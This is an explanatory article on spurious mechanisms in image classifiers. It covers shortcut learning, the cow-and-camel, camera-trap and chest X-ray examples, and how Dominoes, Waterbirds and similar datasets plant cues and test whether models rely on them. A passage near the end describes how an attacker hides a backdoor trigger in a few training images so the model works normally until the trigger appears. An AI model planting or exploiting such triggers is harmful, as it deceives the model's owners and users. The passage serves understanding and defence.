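# Spurious mechanisms in training data: how models come to rely on background cues, and how Dominoes and similar datasets plant them

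## What is a spurious mechanism?

In machine learning, a spurious mechanism is a model's use of an input property that correlates with the right answer in the training data only because of how people collected or built those data. An image classifier that answers "cow" because the ground is green has such a mechanism. It does well on photographs that resemble its training set but badly on photographs of cows on a beach. Researchers study the problem in natural data, such as wildlife photographs and hospital X-rays, and in artificial datasets to which they have deliberately added a misleading property. One of these, Dominoes, joins an easy image that predicts the label to a harder image of the object the model should recognise.

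### Right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers give it labeled images, and it turns each image's pixels into a score for every possible label. A second formula, the loss, measures how far those scores are from the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss. Developers usually hold back a random part of the collection and measure the classifier's accuracy on it after training. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of an image the classifier should use.

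Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. 950 of the cows stand on grass and 50 on sand, while 950 of the camels stand on sand and 50 on grass. A background rule labels any photograph with grass "cow" and any photograph with sand "camel". It ignores the animal, yet it is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs. A shape rule uses the animal's outline. It is right only 90% of the time, because some animals are far off or half hidden, but it is equally accurate on grass and sand.

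| Test photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| As collected (95% on the usual ground) | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds mixed evenly | 50% | 90% |
| Backgrounds reversed (5% on the usual ground) | 5% | 90% |

Photographs held back from the same collection match the top row, so the background rule scores higher in the usual test even though it is the worse rule. Counting both rules as votes would not help either. If the shape rule's mistakes are spread evenly over the collection, the two rules disagree on 280 photographs, and the background rule is right on 190 of them. A procedure designed only to maximize accuracy on this collection should therefore follow the background rule whenever the two disagree.

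In this example, the ground is an attribute, meaning a property of the input that can vary. It is also a cue, because it predicts the label in the training data. The correlation strength is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, here 95%. The animal's shape is the core feature, the attribute that defines the label in the intended task. Test photographs with mixed or reversed backgrounds are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data.

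### The definition

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, use "mechanism" to mean relying on a predictive attribute to produce outputs. They took the idea from Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), who, in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied how networks that rely on different attributes relate to one another in parameter space. Both groups judge a mechanism by behaviour, for example by changing an image's background while keeping the animal and checking whether the prediction changes. This doesn't require examining the network's internals, and Wu and colleagues leave the search for the internal circuits that carry out a mechanism to future work.

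The formal definition starts with how images are generated. Each image comes from a list of latent variables, z = (z₁, …, zₘ), which might represent the animal's shape, the ground and the light. A generating process G turns the list into an image x and a label y, so that (x, y) = G(z). Lubana and colleagues assume that the latents vary independently, and that each image comes from exactly one list, so its latents can in principle be recovered from the image.

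An intervention on one latent sets zᵢ to some chosen value α and leaves the others alone. Running the process forward again yields a counterfactual, for instance the same cow in the same pose on sand. A model with parameters θ is invariant to the intervention if the change does not raise its loss on average. With D for the dataset, f for the model, L for the loss and D[zᵢ → α] for the dataset after the intervention, the condition is:

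L(f(D; θ)) = the average over α of L(f(D[zᵢ → α]; θ))

Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the model with parameters θ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar when I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

The cow and camel rules illustrate the definition, with accuracy used in place of loss. Randomising the ground leaves the shape rule at 90% but lowers the background rule from 95% to 50%. Replacing the animal with a random cow or camel, while keeping the ground and the original label, leaves the background rule at 95% but lowers the shape rule to 50%. Each rule is invariant to the intervention that lowers the other's accuracy, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar, even though their accuracies on the original collection differ by only five points.

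Lubana and colleagues add the proposition that a model invariant to each of two interventions is also invariant to both at once. With ten attributes, an experimenter would then need ten tests instead of one for each of the 1,023 possible combinations. But the proposition assumes that the latents are independent, and a cue is by construction tied to the label. For example, suppose a model takes a majority vote among three yes-or-no cues that always agree in training. Randomising any one cue leaves two correct votes, so accuracy doesn't change and the model passes all three single tests. Randomising two together reduces accuracy to 75%.

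Wu and colleagues' own formula works image by image. A model uses the set of latents I on an image with latents z if

f(g(z′); θ) = f(g(z); θ) for every z′ that agrees with z on I,

where g is the part of the process that produces the image. In words: hold the latents in I fixed, change everything else at will, and the output stays put. This version allows a model to go by shape in clear photographs and by the ground in murky ones, which an average over the dataset would blur. It does need one addition. If the ground alone settles the output, then the ground and the shape together settle it too, so only a smallest such set identifies what the model uses.

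### Two confusing usages

Wu and colleagues do not keep to their own definition. In their abstract they apply the word "mechanisms" to the latent variables themselves, and in their experiments they write of datasets that contain one mechanism or another. It is clearer to use "cue" for what is in the data and "mechanism" for what a model learns. If a dataset has grass behind most of its cows, the grass is a cue, and a model trained on that dataset may or may not learn a mechanism that relies on it.

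The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label, but later describes spurious correlations as involving features that predict the label in the training distribution and stop correlating with it at test time. The later description is right. In the example, the ground predicts the label better than the animal does, which is why a classifier would come to rely on it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a trade-off which implies that such correlations can improve performance on data like the training data. A second survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), faults Ye and colleagues' definition for leaving out cues that match the label perfectly, and argues that the strength of a correlation should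 not affect whether it is spurious.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that this definition does not match what machine-learning researchers worry about. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet the brightness would predict the tides fairly well. Very few of the 65 papers they reviewed relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that failed on new data, that a human would not use, or that did social harm. All of these objections depend on what the developer wants from the model.

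*Navigating Shortcuts* makes the same point with birds. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, and the survey calls this correlation world-induced. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is sampling-induced, because it exists only in the collection. Both are spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the task were to classify by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's plumage would be spurious. What counts as "an accident of how the data were collected" therefore depends on the task. Cows do graze on grass, but if the task is to recognise a cow anywhere, it is an accident that nearly all the photographs come from pastures.

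### Shortcuts and underspecification

Researchers have never settled on one name for this problem. The title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists several. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to understand questions but was responding to the faces of the people asking them.

"Shortcut" is the term closest to "spurious mechanism". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The paper groups decision rules by where they fail. Many fail on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the distribution changes, while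 the intended solution keeps working.

Their demonstration is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category. It could also have solved the training task by using shape or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. The outcome also depended on the type of network, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

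A shortcut is a whole decision rule, which researchers recognise by where it fails, whereas a spurious mechanism is the use of one attribute, which an intervention can isolate. A single model may have both a spurious mechanism and a sound one. "Shortcut" also covers cases that "spurious mechanism" leaves out. For example, Geirhos and colleagues count it as a shortcut when a network recognises animals by skin texture and ignores their outline. This is not a spurious mechanism, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant and not an accident of how the data were collected.

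Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, not of any one model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, changing only the random seed. The copies all scored about the same on the standard ImageNet test, at 75.9% accuracy give or take 0.11 points. Models this similar on one test can behave quite differently on other data. In a genetics example, the team used British patients' data to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, all about equally good on other British patients. Their performance varied far more on non-British patients, and their ranking on one population only weakly predicted their ranking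 on the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call structural failure, where the spurious feature is the better predictor in training. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on information missing from the image, so the most accurate model for those data had to use them. The cow and camel collection is also structural, because the background rule is 95% accurate and the shape rule only 90%. If the shape rule were also 95% accurate, the case would be underspecified, because the two rules would be equally accurate on the collection. Which rule the model learned would then depend on something else, such as the random seed or trained networks' general tendency to favour simpler rules, known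 as simplicity bias.

Repairing a model so that it uses the sound mechanism doesn't lower its accuracy on the ordinary test if the case is underspecified. In a structural case accuracy does fall, by five points in the example, so a team that picks its models by benchmark score will tend to reject the better one.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Bell and Wang trace the cow and camel story to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which opens with three photographs of cows and the tags that a commercial labelling service gave them. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For one cow by the sea, its top five tags included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For another, the closest tag was "mammal".

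Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. These cameras fire when heat or movement sets them off, and they stay in one place, so the background at each site barely changes. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 15 kinds of animal using images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on different days and on images from nine new sites. It got 19.06% of the images wrong at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap.

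A second test shows that the background is at most part of the reason the classifier did poorly at new sites. When Beery and colleagues cropped every image to a box around the animal, errors fell to 8.14% at the familiar sites and 19.56% at the new ones. The gap halved, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites. Cropping also spares the classifier the work of finding the animal, so the background does not account for all of the halving either. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle differ between sites as well, and cropping does not remove those differences. Beery and colleagues also did not intervene in the sense of the definition, by moving the same coyote from one site to another. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the images, pairing them with photographs from the Serengeti to test whether models carry over from one region to another.

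### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

The medical case is better controlled. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, but part of the link between hospital and pneumonia came from the labelling, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted cases where the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

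The study scores models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH test. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

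This shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether such networks do, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
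|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set contains only 39 cases of pneumonia, but there was a clear gap between the two scores after training on either unbalanced set and none after training on the balanced one. The experimenters set the strength of the cue themselves, so this is much firmer evidence of a spurious mechanism than the camera-trap results.

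Retellings have overstated this result. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the researchers behind the shortcut paper, says the classifier "only looked at token types", meaning the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. Zech and colleagues saw strong activation at the markers in the network that identified hospitals, not in the one that diagnosed pneumonia. Even the hospital network did not need the markers, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia network did not ignore the lungs either. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, it still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on either hospital alone.

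## How are Dominoes and similar datasets built?

The chest X-ray study could vary how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, but could not remove the hospital's traces from an image. In an artificial dataset, the experimenter adds the cue, such as a second picture, a small box or a new background, to pictures of the objects a model should recognise. A program can then produce the same picture with a different cue or none.

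### Digits joined to cars and trucks

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced MNIST-CIFAR, the dataset that later versions of Dominoes imitate. It combines images from two standard collections. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels.

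To make an image of the first class, a program

1. takes a handwritten 0 and adds black pixels at the edges until it measures 32 by 32;
2. copies the grey image three times, so that it has red, green and blue channels like a colour photograph;
3. takes a photograph of an automobile;
4. joins the two vertically.

An image of the second class joins a 1 to a truck in the same way. Each combined image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide with three channels, or 6,144 numbers, none of which marks where one picture ends and the other begins. There are 50,000 such images for training and 10,000 for testing.

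Every 0 is paired with an automobile and every 1 with a truck, so the task is underspecified: a model can label all the images correctly from either half. Shah and colleagues were asking which of two equally good predictors a network would use, so they did not need to call either half spurious. Later researchers made the vehicle the object to recognise, which made the digit a spurious cue.

The digit half of each image is easier to classify than the photograph half. A weighted sum of the pixels can separate 0s from 1s, but not automobiles from trucks. Shah and colleagues took this contrast from a numerical dataset they built alongside the images. In one version, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates them. Each of the other 49 numbers also determines the label, but the two classes alternate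 in five bands, so a rule needs four cut-offs. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit corresponds to the first number and the photograph to the banded ones. Shah and colleagues got similar results with other pairs of digits and objects.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs across ten classes, but only 10,000 of the training photographs and 2,000 of the test photographs show automobiles or trucks. If the dataset's published sizes are right, each of these photographs must appear about five times, presumably with different digits, so the photograph half is much less varied than the number of images suggests.

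### The versions that followed

The name "Dominoes" was in use by 2022, when Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues used it in *Agree to Disagree* for three datasets, MM-, MF- and MC-Dominoes. The letters stand for the collections that supply the two halves of each image: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits) and CIFAR-10. Pagliardini and colleagues wanted a hard case in which the cue agrees with the label in every training image, because many existing methods had been designed for data with some exceptions. Some later papers use the name Dominoes but credit the dataset to Shah and colleagues.

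Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the three pairings and made training sets for each with correlation strengths of 100%, 99% and 95% between the cue and the label. The cue, in the top half of each image, is always a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which defines the label, is a 7 or a 9 in the first dataset, a coat or a dress in the second, and a car or a truck in the third. The cue is therefore equally easy to recognise in all three, while the object gets harder. The validation and test sets contain the four combinations of label and top digit in equal numbers, so in half of the test images the top digit is the one associated with the other label in training.

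Lubana and colleagues used all ten CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST both number their classes from 0 to 9, so the researchers paired each class of photographs with the clothing class of the same number. In the standard numbering, aeroplanes go with T-shirts and trucks with ankle boots. In the main comparisons, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the training images include a garment, and the rest have none. The program assembles each image when it is needed for training or testing, which makes it easy to show the same photograph with its usual garment, a random one or none.

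Wu and colleagues added a third source of information to this design. They replaced a small patch of the photograph with random pixels and chose the patch's position according to the label. In a further version, the pixel values also depend on the label. Unlike a garment, the patch covers part of the object, so moving it also changes which part of the object is visible. The photograph, the garment and the patch can each be present or absent, which gives seven possible datasets with at least one present. Three of them contain no usable photograph, so a model trained on them can learn only from the planted cues. Wu and colleagues were studying distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". They used the seven datasets in every combination for the teacher's training, the student's training and the final test.

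Another version contains two planted cues that vary separately. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) called it Dominoes-CMF, for Colored-MNIST-FashionMNIST. The model must tell whether the top half of an image shows a vehicle (aeroplane, car, ship or truck) or an animal (cat, dog, horse or deer). The bottom half shows a digit or a garment, in red or green. It is a digit for 75% of vehicles and a garment for 75% of animals. Colour is the stronger cue, since vehicles go with red and animals with green in 85%, 90% or 95% of the images.

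Two labels, two styles and two colours make eight groups, some of them very small. In the 95% version, both cues mislead in only 500 of the 40,000 images, of which 250 show a vehicle above a green garment and 250 show an animal above a red digit. Where the cues disagree, colour indicates the correct label in 9,500 images and style in 1,500, so predicting from both cues could be no more accurate than predicting from colour alone. Ghaznavi and colleagues built the dataset to simulate a case where a developer has noticed one cue but missed another. They gave some training methods the style labels but withheld the colour labels from every method compared, except in a reference run with full information.

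Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, also used cars, trucks and the digits 0 and 1, but put the digit underneath. Their training set has 3,592 cars with a 0 and 398 with a 1, and 398 trucks with a 0 and 3,592 with a 1, so the correlation strength is 90%. The test set has 490 images in each of these four groups. The training and validation sets total 9,978 images, close to the 10,000 training photographs of cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. There is therefore no sign that photographs were repeated, whereas the sizes of the original dataset imply that some were.

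| Version | Object to recognise | Planted cue | Strength or frequency in training | Remaining training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Car or truck | Digit 0 or 1 | Agrees in 100% | None |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 7 or 9; coat or dress; car or truck | Digit 0 or 1 | Agrees in 100%, 99% or 95% | Wrong digit |
| Lubana and colleagues | Ten CIFAR-10 classes | Garment with the same class number | Present in 60% to 90% | No garment |
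| Wu and colleagues | Ten CIFAR-10 classes | Garment; position of a noise patch | Each present throughout a dataset or absent from it | None |
| Ghaznavi and colleagues | Vehicle or animal | Colour; digit or garment | Colour agrees in 85%, 90% or 95%; style in 75% | Wrong colour, wrong style or both |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | Car or truck | Digit 0 or 1 | Agrees in 90% | Wrong digit |

### Conflicting cues and missing cues

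The last column of the table matters more than the papers usually suggest. Images that break the pattern carry a cue for the wrong label in some versions, but no cue in Lubana and colleagues' version. A figure such as "90%" therefore means different things in the two designs, though it is easy to read it as the same.

In the conflicting design with two classes and a correlation strength of 95%, a rule that uses only the digit is right on 95% of the training images. It is wrong on every image in the two minority groups, where the digit indicates the wrong label, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. On a test set with four equal groups, it averages 50%. In a training set of 10,000 images, the rule mislabels 500, and each of these raises the loss of a model that relies on the digit. A model can label all 10,000 correctly only by using the object or by memorising the exceptions.

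With ten classes and a cue proportion of 90%, a rule that looks only at the garment is right on the 90% of images that have one. It has to guess on the other 10% and is right on a tenth of those, which gives 90% + 1% = 91%. That looks much like the first case, but here no training image pairs a garment with the wrong class. Lowering the cue proportion from 90% to 60% therefore makes the garment rarer but no less reliable.

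This allows a third kind of rule, in which the model follows the garment if there is one and otherwise uses the photograph. The table compares the rules on the assumption that a model using the photograph always recognises the object.

| Rule (ten classes, 90% cue proportion) | Training images | Garment removed | Garment chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment only | 91% | 10% | 10% |
| Garment first, photograph otherwise | 100% | 100% | 10% |
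| Photograph only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rules are equally accurate on the training images and on images without garments. They differ only when a garment indicates the wrong class, which never happens in training. But if the model sometimes misidentifies the photographs, the data favour the second rule. For example, if it identifies 75% of them correctly, the photograph-only rule scores 75% on new images of the same kind, and the garment-first rule scores 97.5%.

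Images with conflicting cues train a model to use the object and penalize it for following the cue. Images with missing cues do only the first. In Yazdan Parast and colleagues' training set, the object conflicts with the digit in 796 of the 7,980 images. Before fine-tuning, Lubana and colleagues trained models on 47,500 images. At a cue proportion of 90%, about 4,750 of these have no garment and none has a wrong one. A method that succeeds on one dataset has therefore solved a different problem from a method that succeeds on the other.

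Lubana and colleagues write of "perfect correlation" when every training image carries its cue, which suggests that the correlation is imperfect when only 90% do. Among the images that have a garment, however, the correlation is perfect at every proportion they used. Calling it imperfect at 90% is defensible if "no garment" counts as one of the cue's values.

A model can also use a cue's absence to predict the class. If a cue appears only on pictures of one class, like the photographer's signature on the waterbirds, a picture without it is more likely to belong to the other class. Lubana and colleagues avoided this by adding garments to the same share of images in every class, so a model can't use an empty half to predict the label.

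### What fills the empty half

Removing a cue from a joined image leaves a space that must be filled to keep the image the same size. For their tests without a cue, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the digit with a black rectangle. They point out that this is not neutral. A handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that tells the digits apart by brightness may treat the rectangle as a very thin 1. It would then still be relying on the top half of the image, even with the digit gone.

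Adding a cue can also disturb a model. In a control experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained a network from scratch on only 2,500 Dominoes images, none of which had a garment. It classified 48.5% of garment-free test images correctly, but only 31% of test images with garments, whether or not the garments matched the labels. Because the network was trained without garments, it could not have learned to rely on them. The 17.5-point drop came simply from unfamiliar content in half of the picture.

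Lubana and colleagues ran the same control on a dataset whose cue is a tiny box inside the photograph, and accuracy barely changed, from 47.5% to 47.4%. The box covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, while a garment in Dominoes takes up as much space as the object. A difference in accuracy between images with and without the cue is therefore weaker evidence that a model relies on the cue in Dominoes than in the box dataset. Comparing accuracy with a correct garment and with a random one is safer, since both fill the space with the same kind of picture.

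### Boxes, colours and collages

The box datasets follow the same plan as Lubana and colleagues' Dominoes, with a cue in some images and none in the others. In the CIFAR-10 version, the cue is a three-by-three-pixel box whose position depends on the class. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, too many for ten positions, so its version also varies the box's colour. The first digit of the class number sets the colour and the second sets the position, so class 37 gets colour 3 at position 7. The colour narrows the label down to ten classes, and the position picks one of them. Because a model has to combine the two, this cue is somewhat harder to use than a garment or a position alone.

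Colored MNIST puts the cue and the object in the same place. The experimenter tints handwritten digits so that colour correlates with the label in training but not in the test. The model is supposed to classify the digits by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues used a version with several correlation strengths alongside their Dominoes experiments. In a joined image, a network can separate the cue from the object by location, for instance by giving no weight to the top half, but it cannot do this with a coloured digit because the same pixels carry both.

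Damien Teney and colleagues extended this approach from two joined pictures to four. Each tile in their collages comes from a different dataset. In training, every tile predicts the label, but in each test set only one does. The test results show which tiles a model has learned to use, and nobody has to decide in advance that one tile is the object and the other three are distractions.

### Waterbirds

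Waterbirds images look more like ordinary photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds from photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) collection and pasted them onto scenes from the Places collection. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that it and its predecessors count seabirds such as gulls, pelicans and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

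In training, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each type is split evenly between land and water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *SwordBench* (2026) give the same group sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
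| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Some papers misreport these numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues list the four training sizes correctly but swap the bird types, so the 56 images appear to show landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land. Yazdan Parast and colleagues give 1,018 waterbirds on water instead of 1,057. Their four groups add up to 4,756, 39 short of the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report, so 1,018 is probably a mistake.

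The table also shows that landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. A model that labelled every image "landbird" would get 78% of the test images right but every waterbird wrong, which is one reason researchers report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average. The two minority groups also differ in size, with 184 training images of landbirds on water but only 56 of waterbirds on land. A large network can fit all of these few exceptions and still fail on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network labelled every training image correctly but scored 60% on the worst test group.

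Waterbirds is one of the conflicting designs, since every bird has a background and in 240 training images the background does not match the type of bird. Like Dominoes, it lets the experimenter change the cue and keep the object. Kirichenko and colleagues made further versions with correlation strengths of 50% and 100%, and one with the birds on plain grey. Waterbirds is more realistic, but it gives the experimenter less control. Its backgrounds are complicated photographs, with many more properties a model could use than a digit or a box has. Forests and lakes differ in colour, texture and brightness, so if a model relies on the background, experimenters cannot tell from the dataset which of these it uses.

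### Planted cues and backdoors

A planted cue resembles a backdoor, in which an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the training images so that the model will later respond to it. Both rely on a network's tendency to learn an easy attribute that predicts the label, and Shah and colleagues mention backdoor attacks as a deliberate use of this weakness. A three-by-three box in the corner of a photograph could serve as either. An experimenter discloses the cue and usually puts it in most of the images, where it agrees with the true label, whereas an attacker hides the trigger, typically puts it in a small share of the images, and ties it to whatever label suits the attack, often a wrong one. The attacker also needs the model to work normally when the trigger is absent, or the model's owner would notice. The missing-cue datasets come closest to this, because a model that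 follows the garment when there is one and the photograph when there is none behaves much like a model with a backdoor, working normally on clean images and failing only when someone adds the wrong garment.

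## How can one tell which cue a model uses?

To find out which cue a model uses, researchers change one attribute of an image and keep the rest, or look at the model's predictions on examples where the cue doesn't match the label. An ordinary test score measures how well the model's rule works on the test images, but doesn't identify the rule. A model with a spurious mechanism passes such a test because the test images carry the same cue as the training images, and a model with a backdoor passes because they lack the trigger.

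### Scrambling one part of the input

Shah and colleagues tested reliance on a block of the input by swapping that block between examples. Let S be the block, such as the digit half of an image, and let Sᶜ be everything else. To make each test example, a program

1. draws an ordinary example with block x^S, remainder x^Sᶜ and label y;
2. draws a second example independently and takes only its block, x̄^S;
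3. puts x̄^S in place of x^S and keeps the label y.

The new block looks like any other digit but carries no information about the label. For a model f, the S-randomised accuracy is the probability that

f(x̄^S, x^Sᶜ) = y.

When the cue S is randomized, a model that relies only on S falls to chance accuracy, which is 0.5 with two equally common classes and 0.1 with ten. A model that is invariant to S keeps its ordinary accuracy.

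Shah and colleagues scrambled each side in turn. They concluded that a model relies exclusively on S only if scrambling S reduces accuracy to 0.5 and scrambling Sᶜ leaves it unchanged. In MNIST-CIFAR, either result almost implies the other. After scrambling, the digit and photograph still match in half of the images. The rest are mismatched, such as a 0 with a truck. The correct label for that image is "truck" when the digits are scrambled and "automobile" when the photographs are, so any answer is right in exactly one of the two tests. If a model labels every unscrambled image correctly, its two accuracies add up to 1.5. A model that relies entirely on one side scores 0.5 when that side is scrambled and 1 when the other is, while a model that relies equally on both scores 0.75 in each test.

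Accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes, so a model could still use the second block to adjust its confidence. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the models' raw scores. In MNIST-CIFAR, scrambling the photographs left the distribution of scores almost unchanged, which is stronger evidence that the networks did not use the photographs.

### Four versions of the test set

Scrambling the cue shows how a model responds to a misleading cue, but not how it responds when the cue is missing. Lubana and colleagues used four versions of their test images: one with the cue as in training, one with the cue removed, one with a random cue, and one with the original cue but a random photograph. In the last version the label still matches the cue, so high accuracy is a sign that the model relies on the cue instead of the photograph.

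The table gives invented scores for three models on a ten-class Dominoes dataset. The cue-only model identifies garments perfectly and guesses when an image has none. The object-only model recognises 80% of the photographs. The mixed model also recognises 80% of the photographs, but bases its answer on the garment in half of the images that have one.

| Model | Cue kept | Cue removed | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
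|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Object only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Mixed | 90% | 80% | 45% | 55% |

Removing the cue does not distinguish the mixed model from the object-only model, since both score 80%. The test is still necessary to distinguish the cue-only model from one that follows the garment when there is one and otherwise uses the photograph. That model would score 100%, 80%, 10% and 100%, which differs from the cue-only model's scores only in the second column.

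### Attributes that share the same pixels

Attributes like shape and texture are harder to test because an experimenter cannot cut them out of a photograph. One approach is to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and see which the model follows. This works poorly if either is hard to recognise. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people could identify the shape in 78% of such images but the texture in only 42%. In the paper's replacement test images, people could identify the shape in 99% and the texture in 87%.

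*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) proposed weakening one attribute at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. Disrupting shape reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks more than disrupting texture did, which suggested that the networks relied more on shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) objected that a larger fall may only mean that the edit destroyed more information.

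They estimated the damage separately from the networks, using a fixed set of hand-designed image features. Let J be the spread between categories in those features divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

1 − J(edited images) / J(original images).

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape, then compared edits that did similar damage. All five convolutional networks now kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping, which reverses the earlier conclusion and suggests that they rely more on texture. However, if the hand-designed features are more sensitive to one kind of edit than a network is, edits with the same damage score will not harm the network equally.

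### Accuracy by group

To measure worst-group accuracy, researchers divide the test images into groups by label and cue value, measure accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. This requires no image editing, but they must already know the cue to define the groups, and small groups give imprecise scores. Waterbirds has only 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so each image changes that group's accuracy by 0.75 percentage points.

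A low score also does not prove that a model learned the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on the usual Waterbirds images and another on the same birds against plain grey. On ordinary test images, the first had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% and the second 75.2%, compared with 91.9% for a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds. The second network's bird training images contained no landscapes, so it could not have learned from them that water goes with waterbirds. Its low score was probably due to the unfamiliar backgrounds in the test images.

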